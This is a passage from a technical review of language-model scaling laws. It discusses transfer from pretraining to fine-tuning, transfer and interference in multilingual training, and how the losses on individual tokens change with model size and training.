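| CommonPile | 29% → under 5% | 16% → under 5% | 19% → under 5% |
| DCLM | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → none | 8% → none |

With Nemotron-CC, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte for science and mathematics and from 3.16 to about 1.61 for the humanities. These are losses on the correct answer to a question that lists all the options. The gap may have narrowed partly because models learned how to answer questions in this format, which would help in every subject. The result does not show that models predict ordinary philosophical and scientific writing equally well.

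#### Varieties of English

Held and colleagues compared varieties of English using the written part of the International Corpus of English. The full corpus contains about a million words for each national variety, collected in the same way in each country. Loss fell for every variety as compute increased, but the gaps with US English changed in different directions. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canada and hardly changed for Singapore. It widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigeria and by 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lanka.

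These changes are small, and a relative gap can widen even when the absolute gap does not. For example, if the loss on US English falls from 1.2 to 0.9 bits per byte while the gap for another variety grows from 4% to 5%, the absolute gap shrinks from 0.048 to 0.045 bits per byte. Kaplan's constant gap would also widen in relative terms as the loss falls. The evidence that varieties differ in their trends is therefore stronger than the evidence that some are falling further behind.

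Across ten varieties of English, the trend had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each country when the corpus was compiled. Held and colleagues take this as evidence that a group's share of the training text affects how fast its loss falls. But ten countries is a small sample, and those with many English speakers online may also differ in other ways, such as how closely their written English resembles that of the United States.

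Model size seems to cause most of these shifts. When Held and colleagues fixed the number of training tokens and enlarged the model, the gaps changed much as they had along the compute frontier. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more text, all varieties improved in parallel. This conflicts with the claim that a model's loss on its training distribution determines its loss elsewhere, regardless of how the model reached that training loss. The claim can still be a good approximation, because differences of less than 1% per tenfold increase in compute would be hard to see on the graphs behind it. The test with more text used only one very small model.

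### Pretraining as a substitute for fine-tuning data

All these experiments test models straight after pretraining. Developers often then fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of the text they care about. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much of that text pretraining replaces.

They trained some transformers only on Python code and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size without pretraining would need to reach the same loss. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed

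D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N leaves out the embeddings, and both amounts of data are in characters.

| Pretraining text | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half ordinary text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula predicts that pretraining on ordinary text is equivalent to about 140 million more characters of Python, or 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues measured roughly 1,000 times, so the formula is off by a factor of about two here. If half the pretraining data is other code, the formula predicts about 550 million characters.

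Ten times as much fine-tuning data raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5, so pretraining multiplies the effective size of a small dataset far more than that of a large one. A model ten times larger raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, about the same as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. This helps explain why pretrained models kept improving with size on a fixed amount of Python, while models without pretraining stopped improving.

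The ordinary text used for pretraining might have contained some Python, which would inflate the apparent transfer. Before fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as they would have if 0.3% of their pretraining text had been Python. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the pretraining text. If hidden Python had explained the transfer, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the transfer came from ordinary text.

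The formula applies only when D_F is at most a tenth of the data that would bring the model within 1% of its best possible loss. Beyond that, the loss barely changes with more data, and small errors in loss become large errors in D_T. Pretraining could even do harm, as small pretrained models with plentiful Python never caught up with models trained only on Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this effect ossification. They had not tuned the training settings for code or fine-tuning, so better settings might remove it. They also tested only Python as a target.

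#### Later transfer laws

The 2021 formula does not include the amount of pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added it, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters:

L = (Ap^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining tokens, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and G is the transfer gap. Even with unlimited pretraining, the loss is E + Gf^(−β), so when G is large, only more fine-tuning data can help. In this law, a given increase in pretraining has the same effect as multiplying the fine-tuning data by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the fine-tuning dataset. In the 2021 formula, that factor shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows. The 2021 formula compares pretraining with no pretraining, while this law compares different amounts of pretraining, but the two would still lead a developer with a large fine-tuning set to different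 decisions.

Fine-tuning can also raise the loss on the pretraining text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) models that increase as a function of model size, the amount of fine-tuning data and the share of pretraining text mixed back in. Fits to models with at most 334 million parameters and 3 million fine-tuning tokens predicted the losses of larger models fine-tuned on up to 30 million tokens, with errors of at most 2.01% on the fine-tuning text and 0.83% on the pretraining text. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) models longer specialized training in a similar way. Its law, fitted to smaller models, explained 93% of the variance in loss among models with 2.7 billion parameters.

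Other researchers have used effective data to choose mixtures of text. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a domain's own data plus a power of the data from all other domains. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) instead gives each pair of domains a fixed exchange rate:

L_i = E_i + b_i × (Σ w_ij n_j)^(−α_i)

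Here n_j is the number of tokens from domain j, and w_ij is how much each of them helps in predicting domain i. Because w_ij is fixed, the law implies that the millionth token of web text helps with code as much as the first, relative to a token of code. The 2021 experiments found that this ratio depends on how much code the model already has. The method refits the law every 1,000 training steps, which should limit the error from treating w_ij as fixed.

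Transfer of this kind also occurs outside text. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the 2021 approach to recordings of the heart's electrical activity and found that pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks, with the largest reduction on the task most similar to the pretraining task.

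## Experiments on training in many languages

The experiments described so far used mostly English text, but developers usually train one model on many languages at once. The loss in each language then depends on the text in the others too. A model trained on a lot of Spanish can use some of what it learned to predict Portuguese, which researchers call transfer. But all the languages share the same parameters, so adding languages leaves less capacity for each one, which is called interference.

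If the total amount of training text is fixed, each added language leaves less text for the others. Their losses would then rise even in a model with more than enough parameters, and this rise is easy to mistake for interference.

Conneau and colleagues introduced the phrase "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) for the decline in performance when a model of fixed size covers more languages. According to *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024), adding similar languages with plenty of text at first improves performance in languages with little text, but beyond some point performance falls in all languages.

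In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Fernandes and colleagues found that changing how often a translation model saw each language pair changed the coefficient of that pair's scaling law but not the exponent, though they tested only two or three pairs at a time. Chang, Arnett and colleagues covered about 250 languages in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), using models with at most 45 million parameters. They found that adding text in other languages helped languages with little text of their own and hurt those with plenty. This makes sense if transfer between languages matters most when a model is short of data, and interference matters most when it is short of parameters.

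### Comparing losses between languages

Bits per byte allow a fair comparison between tokenizers, but not between languages. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters and for each sign in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Suppose that a model needs 20 bits in total to encode each of these translations of "I like chocolate":

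| Language | Sentence | Bytes | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I like chocolate | 16 | 1.25 |
| Chinese | 我喜欢巧克力 | 18 | 1.11 |
| Russian | Я люблю шоколад | 28 | 0.71 |
| Hindi | मुझे चॉकलेट पसंद है | 51 | 0.39 |

The model predicts all four sentences equally well, yet its loss per byte is three times higher in English than in Hindi.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across languages. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) used one tokenizer for 23 languages. For models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, its fits give a loss of 2.83 nats per token for Germanic languages and 0.64 for the languages of India. Much of this gap probably comes from the tokenizer, which splits Indian scripts into many short pieces that are often easy to predict.

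Several multilingual studies use the normalized loss of Tao and colleagues, which corrects for token frequencies. But this loss is still an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens a sentence takes in each language.

Summing the loss over translations of the same sentences gives a fairer comparison between languages, but translated text may be easier to predict than original writing, and grammars differ in what a writer has to specify. For example, Russian past-tense verbs show the gender of a singular subject, unlike English ones.

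Comparing models on the same text with the same tokenizer avoids these problems. If one model's cross-entropy per token is 5% lower than another's, its cross-entropy per byte is also 5% lower. Averages over languages are less reliable because languages with a high loss per token have more weight.

### Whether a language's own share determines its loss

He and colleagues trained more than 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They grouped the 23 languages into five families and proposed that a family's loss depends on its own share of the training text, p, but not on which other families make up the rest:

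L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × p^(−γ)

D is the number of tokens in all languages together, and each family has its own constants. On log-log axes, the plots of loss against a family's share p were parallel lines for different values of N and D, so one exponent γ per family was enough to fit them. For models with 397 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, γ ranged from 0.068 for Germanic languages to 0.131 for Indian ones, which means that halving a family's share raises its loss by 5% to 10%.

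Part of that increase comes from having less text. Under Hoffmann's fit for a model trained mostly on English, cutting the training data from 50 billion tokens to 25 billion raises the loss of a model this size by about 3%. He and colleagues' formula does not separate this effect from interference.

The formula also fails in the limit, because p multiplies the floor E as well. Under the formula, the Germanic loss at a 10% share would stay 17% above its value at full share even if the model and its training text grew without limit. That gap should disappear, because a tenth of an unlimited supply of text is still unlimited.

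To test whether other language families affect a family's loss, He and colleagues fixed the share of text in Romance languages at 20% or 50% and varied how the rest was divided between Germanic and Slavic languages. The loss on Romance languages hardly changed. But when they split the Indian languages into two groups, more text for one group lowered the loss on the other, so related languages helped each other.

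Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, found a counterexample by fixing the share of Chinese and varying the shares of Japanese and Spanish, both from other language families. The loss on Chinese was lower with more Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. A law based only on the share of Chinese explained none of this variation.

The two experiments are compatible. The Romance loss would stay constant whether Germanic and Slavic text helped it equally or not at all. Japanese and Spanish make a more revealing comparison because they differ so much in how useful they are for Chinese. A language's own share therefore doesn't fully describe the training mixture, though it may be enough when the other languages are about equally useful.

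Cao and colleagues kept the formula but replaced p with a weighted sum over all languages:

Θ_j = Σ p_i φ_ij

Here φ_ij measures how much language i helps with language j, on a scale where the most helpful language has a value of 1. The formula of He and colleagues is the special case where φ is 1 within a family and 0 outside it. Cao's team defined φ using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group. It averages how much the loss on language j falls when language i is added to each possible set of the other languages. Ten languages would require training 1,023 models, so they estimated the values from a single run with 50 million parameters. In a check with six languages, a model about five times larger gave nearly the same values, with a correlation of 0.99 across pairs of different languages.

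They then used the law to choose a mixture for a model with 243 million parameters. Its losses on the ten languages added up to 24.11 nats, compared with 24.44 for equal shares and 24.75 for the mixture chosen with the family law. The 24.11 total is only 1.4% lower than with equal shares, so equal shares were already a good choice for this objective.

### Counting other languages as extra data

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran the largest of these studies, with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their text came from MADLAD-400, a web collection in more than 400 languages, and they measured the loss in 48 of them. Their law is the additive law with the amount of data replaced by an effective amount:

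L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i) + τ_other S(D_other)

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, whose loss is being predicted. D_i is the number in each of three other languages that often appear alongside it, and D_other is the number in all remaining languages. The weight τ_i is the value of a token in language i relative to one in the target language. If τ were 0.2 for Spanish with Portuguese as the target, 10 billion Portuguese tokens and 50 billion Spanish tokens would be worth 20 billion Portuguese tokens.

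The function S discounts repeated text, which matters because many languages have little text. It has the same form as the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, which counts the first pass over a text in full and later passes for less.

Longpre and colleagues tested the law on model sizes and language mixtures that they had not used to fit it. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average loss, and negative for worse ones.

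| Law | Held-out model sizes | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Additive law, target language only | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| Law of He and colleagues | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, other languages pooled | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, three languages weighted separately | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Including the other languages made the largest difference for the held-out sizes, and weighting some of them separately helped with new mixtures. This is further evidence that the loss on a language depends on which other languages the model is trained on.

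#### Exponents for single languages

Longpre and colleagues also fitted laws to models trained on one language at a time, with α and β set equal. The exponent was 0.41 for English, 0.64 for French, 0.63 for Russian, 0.46 for Chinese, 0.39 for Hindi and 0.26 for Swahili. They still describe the compute-optimal curves as nearly parallel, because differences in the floor and the coefficients offset much of the difference in exponents.

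The choice of tokenizer changed the exponents as much as the choice of language did. When a multilingual vocabulary replaced the French one, the French exponent fell from 0.64 to 0.45, while the English exponent rose from 0.41 to 0.63. Yet the French fits with either vocabulary predict a loss of about 0.95 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Loss clearly falls smoothly with scale in each language, but these fits are weak evidence that some languages have steeper power laws than others.

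#### Transfer between pairs of languages

To measure transfer directly, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on one language, and others on an equal mix of that language and a second one. If the single-language model reaches some loss after d tokens, and the bilingual model needs d_bi tokens in total to reach the same loss, the transfer score is

(2d − d_bi) / d

A score of 0 means that the second language neither helped nor hurt, because the bilingual model needed as much text in the first language as a monolingual model did. A score of 1 would mean that text in the second language was as useful as text in the first. The experiments used a d of 42 billion tokens.

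The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. This means the bilingual models needed about 12% and 20% more text in the target language, respectively, than a single-language model, so interference outweighed transfer for the typical pair. Closely related pairs scored higher, and some, such as Spanish and Portuguese, had positive scores. Scores rose with model size, as expected if the languages must share a limited number of parameters, and fell with longer training.

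The full matrix covers 38 languages, or 1,444 combinations, but most of its entries are estimates. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 or 90 scores directly (the paper gives both numbers), all among ten widely used languages. For the rest, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language and recorded how its loss changed in the others. A statistical model then converted these changes into transfer scores. In tests on the measured pairs, it explained 85% of the variance.

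That accuracy may not hold for languages with much less text. The strongly negative scores for Urdu and Pashto are all estimates, and so are the scores for Hebrew, which surprisingly ranks among the five most helpful languages for 11 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. English ranks in the top five most often, for 19 of the 30.

Transfer was also often one-sided. Across all pairs, the scores in the two directions had a correlation of only −0.11, although transfer tended to be about equal in both directions between languages that shared both a family and a script. A single measure of similarity between two languages therefore cannot replace the two separate weights.

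#### Starting from a multilingual model

Multilingual training can also help a developer who wants only one language. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from the 420-language checkpoint. Starting from the checkpoint gave a lower loss at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison leaves out the trillion tokens used to train the checkpoint, which is reasonable only if somebody else has already done that training.

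### The cost of adding languages

To find out how much larger a model must be to cover more languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each. They fitted another law, in which K is the number of languages and D_t is again the number of tokens in the target language:

L = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D_t^β

A positive φ means that more languages require more parameters, which is interference. A negative ψ means that each language needs less text of its own as languages are added, which is transfer. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so both effects are present but small.

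If the number of languages grows by a factor of r, the model-size term stays the same when N grows by a factor of r^(φ/α), and the data term stays the same when D_t changes by a factor of r^(ψ/β). The total amount of text, K × D_t, then grows by a factor of r^(1+ψ/β). With four times as many languages, keeping each language's predicted loss the same requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

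Compute grows to about 3.8 times the original (1.4 × 2.74). Training four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the original compute, so transfer and interference nearly cancel. The main saving is in parameters, since one model 1.4 times the original size replaces four. The fit is not precise enough to show which effect is larger, because if ψ were −0.03 instead of −0.04, the shared model would need slightly more compute than the four separate ones.

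#### Experiments with up to 200 languages

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 model configurations on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, which gave 26,300 measurements of loss in single languages. Many were mixture-of-experts models, which store several alternative blocks of parameters in each layer and use only one of them for each token, so they can store more parameters without using more compute per token. The models used 93 million to 590 million parameters per token, including embeddings.

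The experiments compared models that had seen the same amount of text in a given language, which separates interference between languages from the effect of having less text. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the average loss in the original 12 by 0.080 nats per token in ordinary models, but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts. The increase was 83% smaller on average with experts, and between 66% and 84% smaller in three repetitions with different random seeds at one model size. This supports the idea that languages compete for parameters.

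The effect also changed during training. In models with 190 million active parameters and 32 experts, the 200-language mixture lowered the loss in the original languages by 0.03 to 0.05 nats after 2 billion tokens, but raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 nats after 4 billion. Transfer outweighed interference early on but not later, which fits Chang, Arnett and colleagues' finding that extra languages help most when data is scarce.

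Dag and colleagues fitted published multilingual laws to runs with at most 50 languages and used them to predict the losses with 200. The predictions were poor, with a typical error of 1.54 nats for an adapted version of the family law and 0.63 for the ATLAS law with K. The error was only 0.10 for an additive law that left out the other languages, and 0.04 for Dag's own law. This test was especially difficult for the laws with K or p, probably because 38 of the 50 languages appeared in only one of the mixtures used for fitting. Each language had its own constants, so those runs could not be used to estimate how the loss changes as languages are added.

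Repeated text was another source of error. Dag and colleagues also trained a larger model on 200 languages, going through the available text more than four times in 137 of them. Accounting for repetition reduced their law's error on this model from 0.32 to 0.17 nats, still much larger than its errors within the original range of model sizes.

In one example from Dag and colleagues, going from 50 to 200 languages took 1.92 times the compute to restore the average loss of the original 50, about half the 3.8 times that ATLAS predicts for a fourfold increase. Most of the difference arises because ATLAS gave every language an equal share of the text, while Dag and colleagues gave smaller shares to languages with less text, including most of the added ones. Keeping the amount of text in each original language constant therefore took only 1.75 times the compute in their example, compared with 4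 times under equal shares. The shared model needed about 10% more compute than this baseline in Dag's example and 4% less under the ATLAS law, so the net effect of sharing was close to zero in both studies.

The interference may not be a fundamental limit. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed for an ideal multilingual representation grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. The proof concerns how a model could arrange its internal representations, not the loss it reaches after training, and quality still declined with more languages in the paper's own experiments.

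Larger grids of training runs could give more precise laws for each language. The OpenEuroLLM project has trained multilingual models at 36 combinations of model size and amount of data, with 206 million to 1.26 billion parameters and 6 billion to 300 billion tokens. So far, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues have used these runs to test ways of fitting a scaling law with less compute (*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, 2026).

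Separate laws matter because an average can hide increases in loss for individual languages. When Dag and colleagues had restored the average loss of the original 50 languages, 32 of them still had a higher loss than before. Bringing all 50 back to their earlier loss took 2.32 times the original compute.

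## Measurements of loss on individual tokens

The average loss on a text combines tokens that a model predicts easily with others that it can hardly predict at all. It can hide differences between them, just as an average over languages can hide a rising loss in some of them. To see how the smooth curve of average loss arises, researchers have recorded the loss on each token for models of several sizes or at several points during training.

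### Position in the context

Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each of the 1,024 positions in the context. For a model of fixed size, the loss fell roughly as a power of the position, as the model had more preceding text to use. Larger models had lower loss at every position except the first, which has no preceding text. Their loss also fell faster over the early tokens, which suggests that they need less context to recognize a pattern.

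During training, the model learned to use nearby tokens first and distant ones later. Models trained with a context of only 8 tokens predicted the very early tokens in the context better than the largest models trained with 1,024, probably because they could use all their capacity for short contexts. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether the power law relating loss to token position comes from the text or from the network and its training.

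### Abrupt and gradual improvement

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, compared seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The average loss of the six smallest models fell with an exponent of 0.083. The largest was off the trend, and they left it out of the fit.

Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and became more common as the models grew. Tokens with near-zero loss added little to the average loss, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave them a probability between 1/32 and 1/1,024.

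The loss on some tokens hardly changed over several model sizes and then dropped sharply at a single size, while on others it fell gradually. Most tokens improved at more than one size.

### The quantization model

To explain how abrupt changes could produce a smooth average, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a model learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Examples are a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently needed ones first. The share of tokens that need the k-th skill follows a power law:

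p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill. Its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterward. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The irreducible loss is a, and the reducible loss falls as n^(−α).

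In a hypothetical example with α = 0.301, a = 1 nat and b = 5 nats, every token's loss drops from 5 nats to 1 nat in a single step.

| Skills learned | Share of tokens needing a skill not yet learned | Average loss, nats | Drop from the next skill, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 3.98 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 42% | 2.67 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 21% | 1.85 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 1.42 | 0.00013 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 1.21 | 0.000006 |

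The first few steps would be visible in a graph of the average. After 100 skills, each step is much smaller than the difference between repeated training runs, and the curve looks smooth. From there on, each tenfold increase in the number of skills halves the reducible loss.

#### Exponents for model size and data

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a model needs to see a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A text of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so D × p_n = τ for the last skill learned. Therefore n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

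The data exponent is smaller because later skills are rarer. In the example, learning ten times as many skills takes a model ten times as large but 20 times as much text. If the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k, the same exponent applies to the number of steps in a single pass through the data. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), Hutter predicted this data exponent in 2021 using a toy model.

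In this model, the number of skills the network learns depends on whether parameters or data are scarcer, because the scarcer one sets the limit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in a smooth joint law, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. The grid experiments showed this kind of interaction, which the additive law excludes.

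#### Predicted and measured exponents

The table lists the data exponent that the quantization model predicts from each measured model-size exponent. All the fits except Kaplan's use the additive law.

| Fit | Model-size exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
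| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Videau and colleagues, StepFun runs | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Ardalani and colleagues, starting web text | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The measured exponent is above the prediction in every row except the last. Michaud and colleagues noted that Hoffmann's exponents for model size and data were slightly closer to their prediction than to being equal, but they concluded that published exponents were too messy to confirm or contradict their model. A later refit of Hoffmann's runs removed this slight support because it gave two nearly equal exponents.

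A mismatch is also weak evidence against the model, because exponents differed from the theory even in a task built to satisfy its assumptions. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits in a string had an odd or even sum. They made some subtasks much more common than others, with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, and the average followed a power law, as predicted. But the exponent for training steps was about 0.45, not the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than assumed.

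#### Looking for the skills

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta in the smallest Pythia model. For each of 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that token would move the parameters. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same mechanism to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers.

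If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. Since α = |slope| − 1, α could be anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.44, a range that includes nearly every exponent for model size in this field. On the toy task, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave −1.1. The group sizes are therefore compatible with the model but are only a weak test of it.

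*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that many quanta do not correspond to recognizable skills, and that the theory treats quanta as independent although skills build on one another. Michaud and colleagues said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption. They could explain a gradual fall in a token's loss by saying that the token depends on many quanta, but a smooth underlying process might be simpler.

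### Learning times in larger runs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea on more than 110 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))]

Here t is the training step, Δ is the total drop and λ sets how abrupt the drop is. The learning time τ marks the middle of the drop and is not the threshold in the quantization model. In other fits, t was the amount of data or the model size, measured by compute per token.

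The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer later. Wang and colleagues replaced each token's drop with the same average shape, placed at that token's learning time. The sum of these shapes closely matched the rate at which the average loss fell, whether they varied training steps, data or model size. In four checks with a 19-million-parameter model, using different texts and tokenizers, this sum explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in that rate.

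Part of this agreement is expected, because curves that fit the individual losses well must add up to nearly the right total. The more informative result is that one shape works for all tokens, so differences in timing account for most of the average curve. The fit does not show that learning is abrupt, because an S-shaped curve with a small λ falls slowly. It also does not explain why the learning times follow a power law.

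To examine the cause more directly, the researchers trained a model on artificial arithmetic problems with 1 to 10 operations, with every length equally common. The model learned the short problems first, and its average loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following a power law. The mix of easy and hard examples can therefore determine the shape of the loss curve.

Wang and colleagues found that the language models learned common tokens before rare ones and general web text before code. The models also learned tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context, in line with Kaplan's measurements. When the researchers gave more weight to passages whose tokens a model was about to learn, its validation loss fell 11% faster.

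### Tokens that stop improving or get worse

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tracked six of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, through training. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity across the saved checkpoints and classified the token as falling or rising if the slope was statistically significant. They classified a token as stagnant if its slope was not significant and its perplexity started and ended within 5% of its average.

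Tokens whose loss had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training also stagnated in larger models. Many were prepositions, articles or punctuation marks. Tokens whose loss had stagnated in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones, so the largest model had finished learning more of the text than the smaller ones had.

Some tokens became steadily harder for the 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict, while in larger models their perplexity first rose and then fell. Results from a small model can therefore be misleading about how the loss on a particular token will change with scale. But when Xia and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same overall perplexity, the perplexity curves for most groups of tokens nearly coincided.

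They also looked for text on which larger models do worse. Larger models still had lower perplexity when words were replaced with random ones, even on completely random tokens. They then generated text from the difference between a small model's probabilities and a large one's. This text was grammatical but made little sense, and its perplexity rose with model size, even in a different family of models.

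In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured how common each pattern was. They trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and recorded its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens after every billion training tokens.

| Change in loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Fell | 26% |
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Stayed high | 11% |
| Rose | 12% |

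Only about a quarter of the tokens improved clearly, but the shares depend on the cutoff. Lin and colleagues counted a token's loss as falling or rising only if it changed by more than 0.2. Under Kaplan's law, doubling the size of a model with a loss of 3 nats lowers its average loss by about 0.15, so a token could improve by more than that and still count as unchanged. The model had also already finished its original training, so these shares do not describe a model trained from scratch.

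### Loss deceleration

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, argue that training slows down because improvements on some tokens increasingly cancel against losses on others. On log-log axes, their training curves consisted of two nearly straight lines, with a much flatter slope after the first few thousand steps. They call this change loss deceleration. After it, the loss at step T is approximately

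L(T) = L_d × (t_d/T)^r

where t_d and L_d are the step and the loss at the break, and r is the slope afterward. The table shows some of their models and one from the OLMo family.

| Parameters | Loss at the break | Slope after the break | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

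Larger models reach a lower loss before the break and improve faster after it. The loss gap between the 14-million-parameter and 472-million-parameter models had already reached 0.89 of its final 1.08 nats at the break.

To measure cancellation, Mircea and colleagues compared the net change in loss with the sum of the individual changes, ignoring their signs:

interference = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

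If one token's loss falls by 0.5 nats and another's rises by 0.3, the changes total 0.8 nats but the net change is only 0.2. The interference is 0.75, the fraction of the total that cancels out. During deceleration, interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself reduces the net improvement by a factor of ten. The average size of the individual changes shrank only by a factor of 1.5. Larger models had less interference after the break.

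Interference can be high even if learning one token doesn't harm another. If every token's loss moved randomly by 0.5 nats between two saved models while the average fell by 0.025, the interference would also be 0.95. Mircea and colleagues found that interference was lower over longer intervals, as would happen if some of the changes were temporary. They also found that the gradients for different tokens increasingly pointed in opposite directions around the time of the slowdown. This makes real conflict between tokens plausible, but doesn't show how much of the slowdown it causes.

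Their explanation also differs from Wang and colleagues' explanation that progress slows because fewer tokens remain to be learned at each stage. Both explanations could be true, since the S-shaped fits include tokens whose loss rises.

### Information lost in the average

Two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that averaging therefore discards information that could help predict a model's accuracy on tasks. They trained a neural network to forecast a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks from the first 20% of its training run. The network's inputs were the accuracies so far and the language model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens.

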